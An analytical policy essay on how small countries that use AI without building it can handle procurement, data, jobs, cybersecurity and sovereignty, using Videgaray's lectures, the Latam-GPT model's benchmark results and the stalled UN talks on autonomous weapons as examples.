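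These safeguards focus on risk, but they also cost money. An audit that costs the same for a large contractor and a start-up is a heavier burden on the start-up, so a demanding contract could keep out the same companies as a ten-year rule. The World Privacy Forum (2024) described an official at Chile's social security regulator who had to balance cost and competition against legal and ethical demands. The directive is also non-binding, and it is too recent for there to be much evidence of its results.

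Bonilla Prieto and colleagues found that Latin America generally has no specific, binding rules for buying AI. Colombia is a partial exception, because a 2025 directive from its inspector general and ombudsman requires particular clauses in contracts that involve algorithms. The European Union published model clauses that year, with duties that vary by level of risk. A small government could adapt them instead of drafting its own.

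### Data before models

A government that buys a good model may have little usable data to connect it to. Videgaray called Barbados "a tourism powerhouse" and asked whether it was gathering and using all its data. He said the data would make the country more competitive only if somebody cleaned it and stored it properly.

If the airport, a hotel and a museum each record the same visitor but spell her name differently, a computer counts her as three people. Cleaning the data means finding such duplicates and correcting errors. Storing it properly means keeping it where authorised programs can search it. In his slides, Videgaray suggests cloud services for both tables and unstructured material such as reviews. The tourism board could then find out which visitors return, or predict which weeks hotels will be empty. It would also have to decide who may see an individual visitor's records.

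Latin American governments have made more progress on rules and skills than on making data available. CENIA's *Enabling Factors* (2025), part of an index of AI in 19 countries, reports that the average score for data rose from 35.7 to 47.73 out of 100. The increase came from better capacity and governance, while 15 of the 19 countries still scored below 50 on the availability of data. In Colombia, for example, only about 40% of public purchasing, by value, goes through electronic platforms, so software that searched those platforms for collusion would miss most of the spending.

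### Jobs and cybersecurity

Videgaray told the Barbados audience that disruption to jobs was certain and that only its speed and severity were in doubt. He recommended retraining and said governments should also evaluate income transfers to workers who lose out. In July 2026, economists published a letter arguing that existing institutions were unprepared for the economic changes AI would bring, according to Expansión's *Economistas y premios Nobel piden crear nuevas políticas ante el impacto económico* (2026). Fifteen Nobel laureates and specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported it. The letter shows that many experts share Videgaray's concern, but it does not measure how many jobs are at risk.

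Paying for transfers could be especially hard for taker countries. If a hotel in Barbados replaces ten booking clerks with a foreign AI service, the government loses the clerks' income tax and may have to support them, while much of the supplier's profit is taxable elsewhere. Videgaray does not say on his slide where the money would come from.

Videgaray told governments not to wait on cybersecurity, because AI makes attackers better. In *The Emergence of AI*, a paper from the central bank that hosted the lecture, Landis (2026) likewise warns that AI may increase cyber risk to Barbados's financial system. Open-weight models make delay more dangerous because they trail closed models by only months, so an attacker can expect to download a model with today's leading abilities next year.

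Videgaray asked governments to put talent, time and money into their defences, but small governments are short of all three. Nation News (2025) reported that a speaker at a lecture in Barbados called the region's digital budgets woefully inadequate and put Barbados's at about $30 million, which has to cover far more than security.

### Whether AI is an equaliser

Videgaray describes AI in his slides as "in many ways, a global equalizer". He argued in the Princeton talk that a patient in a rich country probably already has a very good doctor, while one in sub-Saharan Africa may struggle to find a specialist. The same AI assistance therefore helps the second patient more.

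Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tested this kind of assistance with OpenAI in 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes, and others worked without it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The share of patients who said they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI helped evaluate a tool built on its own model. The clinics also already had electronic records and trained staff, which many places without specialists lack.

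The World Bank ran a randomised trial of AI tutoring in secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students used Microsoft Copilot, with teachers present, in after-school English sessions over six weeks. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to the control group, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Because the control group had no extra sessions, some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time. Girls gained more than boys, which may have narrowed the gap between them. Students who had started with better marks also gained more, which may have widened their lead over weaker students.

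Both trials support Videgaray's claim that AI can be useful where experts are scarce. Neither compares the benefit with the benefit in a rich country, so they do not show that poorer countries gain more. Even if they do, AI will narrow the gap between countries only if enough people in poorer countries use it. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. At those rates, the average user in the South would have to gain about 75% more than the average user in the North for the benefit per working-age person to be equal.

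Latin America is a partial exception. It accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI websites, more than its share of internet users, according to the *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025) from ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for the region. But readiness varies widely between countries in the index. Chile leads with 70.56 points, followed by Brazil with 67.39, then Uruguay, Argentina and Mexico, as Ekos' *Ecuador se ubica en la mitad baja del ranking regional* reports. Ecuador, Peru, the Dominican Republic and Costa Rica are in a middle group that mostly adopts AI without developing its own capabilities. According to the index, this limits the long-term gains in productivity and growth.

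That warning challenges Videgaray's hopes for countries that only use AI, though his three levels suggest another explanation. Chatbot visits are mostly level-one use, which anyone with a phone can manage. He expects larger gains from redesigning how a clinic or permit office works, which requires good data, capable staff and leaders willing to change the process.

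## Should countries build their own AI or bargain together?

Many governments outside the leading AI powers want data and compute sovereignty, which means national control over their data and the machines that process it. Videgaray would rather they sought guarantees from suppliers, because of AI's economies of scale. In the Princeton talk, he said only that it was "not clear" that the sovereign route was efficient. He also lists public spending on connectivity and on power for data centres among the ordinary tools of AI policy, so he does not oppose every national project.

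Economies of scale affect running a model as well as training one. Suppose a government's data centre costs $10 million a year, whether or not anybody uses it. If its chips are busy 20% of the time, each hour of useful work costs four times as much as it would at 80%. A cloud company with customers on several continents can keep its chips busy around the clock, but a small country's officials all work roughly the same hours.

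A rule that data must stay in the country has a similar drawback, because foreign suppliers must rent local machines or leave the market. The rule may also do little for the people it is meant to protect. If an American model gives a Costa Rican patient bad advice, running the model in San José does not strengthen her claim against its developer.

But Videgaray's complaint that models run beyond the reach of the countries that use them is also an argument for localisation. A Costa Rican court can order a data centre in San José to hand over its records, but it cannot easily do that to one in Virginia. Localisation gives a country some legal authority over whoever runs the data centre, but not over the company that trained the model.

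### What the advocates of sovereignty want

Four months after the Princeton talk, nine Mexican experts called for a "sovereign" AI policy in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024). Mexico's foreign ministry, which Videgaray once led, had nominated some of them to an international partnership on AI, and others belonged to a feminist research network. They complain that many countries of the global South contribute natural resources, data, cheap labour and consumers to AI but have little say in how the world governs it. They want Mexico to decide which part of the AI value chain it should occupy.

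They call a policy "sovereign" if it starts from the priorities, needs and rights of Mexico's population. One of their 14 main recommendations is to invest in public computing capacity and data centres. They give national security, personal data and cyberattacks as reasons, but do not estimate the cost. Several of their other recommendations, such as transparent procurement and compensation for harm, are close to Videgaray's advice.

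Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, used much stronger language in August 2025. She warned at a regional arts festival that the Caribbean risked "being recolonised again", according to Guardian Media, a news company in Trinidad and Tobago. She held up her phone and said the colonisers were "coming straight into your heads and your minds" this time, rather than arriving in a fleet. She called for education reform, stronger regional governance and safeguards for democracy, and had already urged Caribbean leaders to take collective control of how information is produced and spread. None of these measures requires a Caribbean data centre, so Videgaray's argument about economies of scale does not apply to them.

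Dominic Smith, Trinidad and Tobago's minister of public administration and AI, rejected the comparison with colonisation. He said AI was a tool with no intentions and that the Caribbean should lead in shaping its responsible use. But he accepted that the most developed countries dominate the information that goes into AI systems, which is much of what worries Mottley. A country can lose influence over what its children learn even if AI has no intentions. The Trinidad-born physicist Stephon Alexander sided with Mottley and said AI-driven disinformation campaigns were already happening. He suggested that researchers from the Caribbean diaspora help write the region's laws.

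### Four aims and what each requires

People who call for AI sovereignty may want protection against being cut off from foreign AI, a domestic industry, democratic control, or AI that understands their language and culture. Videgaray's objection is much stronger against some of these aims than others.

To keep essential services going if it is cut off from foreign AI, a country needs a downloaded open-weight model and enough machines to run it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a few high-end graphics chips can hold one copy. A national health service would need many more chips to serve all its doctors at once. Even so, a government can buy reserve machines for emergencies and use cheaper foreign services the rest of the time.

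A government that wants a domestic industry has to choose which one. If it makes local start-ups use a national data centre that charges more than a foreign cloud company, it helps the data centre at the start-ups' expense. Videgaray expects the opportunities to be in the start-ups.

Owning the machines does not guarantee democratic control of AI, which depends on who makes the decisions. A ministry can use a national data centre in secret, and a country that rents all its AI can still require public consultation before a welfare agency automates its decisions. Ricaurte and colleagues ask for this kind of participation, especially by the groups AI is most likely to harm.

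Language and culture are the most plausible reason for a country to want its own model. Latin America has tried this.

### Latam-GPT as a test

CENIA, the Chilean centre that also helped develop the building-permit tool, led the work on Latam-GPT and presented it in February 2026. At the launch, President Gabriel Boric said that extensive information was available on the siege of Calais but little on the siege of Chillán, in Chile's war of independence (De Santos Pascual, 2026, *What is Latam-GPT*). The model is meant for developers to build their own products on.

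CENIA built Latam-GPT from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to a copy of the model's documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The team trained it further on about 297 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of regional text, which more than 75 institutions helped gather, and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Meta's licence still applies. The team developed the first version on Amazon's cloud. The model now runs on Microsoft's, and Microsoft has promised $250,000 in credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Latam-GPT is therefore a large example of the downstream adaptation Videgaray recommends, although its supporters describe it as a step towards sovereignty.

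LatamGPT was also cheap. CENIA put in about $300,000 and the regional development bank CAF another $250,000, according to Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. The total is well under 1% of the cost of the most expensive training run. This excludes a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, intended for future versions, which cost about $5 million according to De Santos Pascual and $10 million according to Rivero.

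CENIA released the weights on 1 June without test results, so Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests in Spanish for *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. He compared the model with Meta's instruction-following version of the same Llama and with two newer, smaller open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
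|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT answered about 2,000 more of CHOCLO's 104,847 questions correctly than Llama did, a lead too large to be luck but small enough that most users would not notice it. CHOCLO also comes from the same CENIA project as Latam-GPT. On Trueque, which has only 500 questions, Latam-GPT beat Llama by 13 questions, which could easily be chance. Gemma beat both models by a wide margin with less than half as many parameters.

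The extra training seems to have weakened the model's academic reasoning. Latam-GPT scored 16 points below Llama in that area, although both started from the same base model. Araujo suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material, but he can't check without the version from before the fine-tuning, which CENIA has not released. He ran nearly all the tests only once and used another AI model to mark the cultural ones, so small differences mean little, but 16 points on nearly 12,000 questions is a substantial gap.

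### Whether culture needs its own model

Videgaray thought local developers could correct much of the English and Western slant in base models. Araujo's results lead him to ask, similarly, whether the region needs to train a model at all or should instead collect data that can improve any model. For example, developers could put the Latam-GPT material in a library that a stronger model can search, and keep using that library when they switch to a better model.

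Araujo did not rerun CHOCLO after giving Gemma such a library, but that would be a good test. Retrieval would probably help with facts about a Peruvian festival, but it might help less with understanding how people speak. That understanding interests Digevo, a Chilean company that is one of Latam-GPT's first business users. Digevo plans to build customer-service bots for airlines and shops, and its director told reporters that Latam-GPT recognises slang and idioms.

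General models may also improve without regional help. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) compares their answers to cultural questions, asked in Spanish, about Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America. A small Llama model got 76.0% right for Spain and 69.2% for Latin America, a gap of about seven points. The much larger Mistral-large got 87.6% and 85.4%, a gap of about two. This fits the CHOCLO results, where the older but larger Llama did better than both newer, smaller models. Still, even Mistral-large did slightly worse on Latin America, so a model's ability to answer in a region's language does not guarantee accurate answers about that region.

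Few people seem to use Latam-GPT so far. Its Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads in late July, though that is only a rough guide, because one company could download the model once and serve a million customers. In October, TeleSemana reported that CENIA and Microsoft were planning case studies in education, health and public services, but that their agreement had not yet produced a finished application.

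Latam-GPT's documentation also makes the companies that build on it responsible for testing it and limiting its use. A school in Ecuador that relied on the model would have a supplier closer to home, but not the guarantees that Videgaray thinks takers should demand.

### Why global rules are hard to agree

Videgaray thought that global regulation would clearly benefit most countries, because they are "small for AI purposes", but that it was very difficult to achieve. His example was the talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. He said the talks had begun in 2018 and were meant to finish by the end of 2019, but they still had no result in April 2024.

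Countries still have no binding rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they discuss these weapons, met to decide whether to start negotiating such rules. A clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Mexico, Brazil and Panama were among seven countries that wanted to negotiate it within a year, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

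The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group, describes how the majority weakened its text during the final night to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By two in the morning, the text only proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, they will keep talking until 2028.

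Videgaray's pessimism about this example was justified. But the talks failed under a rule that gives every military power a veto, and countries can write a treaty without the powers that object. Many did so for landmines in the 1990s, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on AI weapons would bind Mexico and Panama but not the countries with the most advanced weapons, so at first it would work mainly by making those weapons less acceptable.

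### What the UN and Britain offer

For civilian AI, the UN has chosen bodies that inform governments without binding them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two of the same nationality, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. A country like Barbados, whose government could not afford such a panel itself, can use the panel's findings for free and take part in the dialogue. This is close to the exchange of knowledge that Videgaray proposed at the UN in 2017.

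On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which is still only a proposal, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure could be especially useful to countries that use AI but do not build it, because a hospital in Lesotho, for example, would learn of a model's failures elsewhere before buying it. Mexico, Brazil and Argentina can argue for such terms themselves as G20 members, but Costa Rica and Barbados would depend on others to do so.

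### Sharing information and bargaining together

Videgaray advises countries to share information, but in the Princeton talk he did not suggest that they bargain with suppliers or buy AI together. Others have called for more collective action. Brookings proposes harmonised rules, and Ricaurte and colleagues want Latin American countries to work together on data protection across borders.

Bargaining together could give small markets enough leverage over a supplier, provided they agree on the wording of their demands. An island that brings a supplier only $250,000 a year cannot make it meet a demand that costs $1 million. If ten such islands make the same demand and the supplier can meet it once for all of them, it earns $2.5 million and stays. But if each island makes a different demand that costs $1 million to meet, the supplier leaves all ten.

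The islands also have to stay together. The supplier could offer some of them a discount in return for dropping the demand, and once seven had accepted, the other three would be too small to matter. Sharing information depends less on the group staying together, because a frank report on a failed chatbot in Jamaica helps Barbados even if nobody else shares anything.

Unlike the weapons talks, a coalition of takers does not need Russia's or America's consent, but it can still fail for internal reasons. Rivero recalls that in 2009 the South American bloc UNASUR announced a fibre-optic network to reduce the region's dependence on internet routes through the United States. Its members disagreed and ran short of money, and nobody built it. Latam-GPT, which involved people from 15 countries, did better, perhaps because it cost little and did not require governments to give up any control.

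### Where the two sides part

Chile's science minister, Aldo Valle, argued that Latin America could not remain a passive user of AI because it might lose part of its traditions. Videgaray thinks users can gain a great deal if they adapt AI well. The evidence on how many people use AI favours him. Microsoft estimated that 29.7% of working-age people in Costa Rica used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 24% in Chile and 28.8% in the Global North, according to TeleSemana. Costa Rica reached that rate without leading a national model project. These figures do not measure where the profits go or what happens to traditions, so they do not address Valle's main worry.

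The two sides also value the experience of building a model differently. Rivero thinks the real benefit of Latam-GPT may be the skills and research networks it created. More than 200 people worked on it, so its $550,000 comes to less than $2,750 per person, which is cheap for a training programme even if nobody uses the model. Videgaray also wants more expertise, and building a model is a reasonable way to get some. The benefit depends on whether those people stay, and Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* warns that most countries lose their best AI researchers to better-paid work in richer ones.

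They disagree most sharply about what happens if a foreign government cuts off supply. A promise from OpenAI to keep serving Costa Rica would be worth little if Washington banned the service, because a contract does not exempt a company from its own country's laws. Videgaray himself pointed out that the United States restricts semiconductor exports to China. Unlike a guarantee, a reserve of machines and open-weight models can cover this risk, at least until the machines wear out. If a reserve cost $5 million a year and would prevent $500 million in losses, it would pay for itself once the chance of a cut-off exceeded 1% a year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, which is surely higher for some countries than for others.
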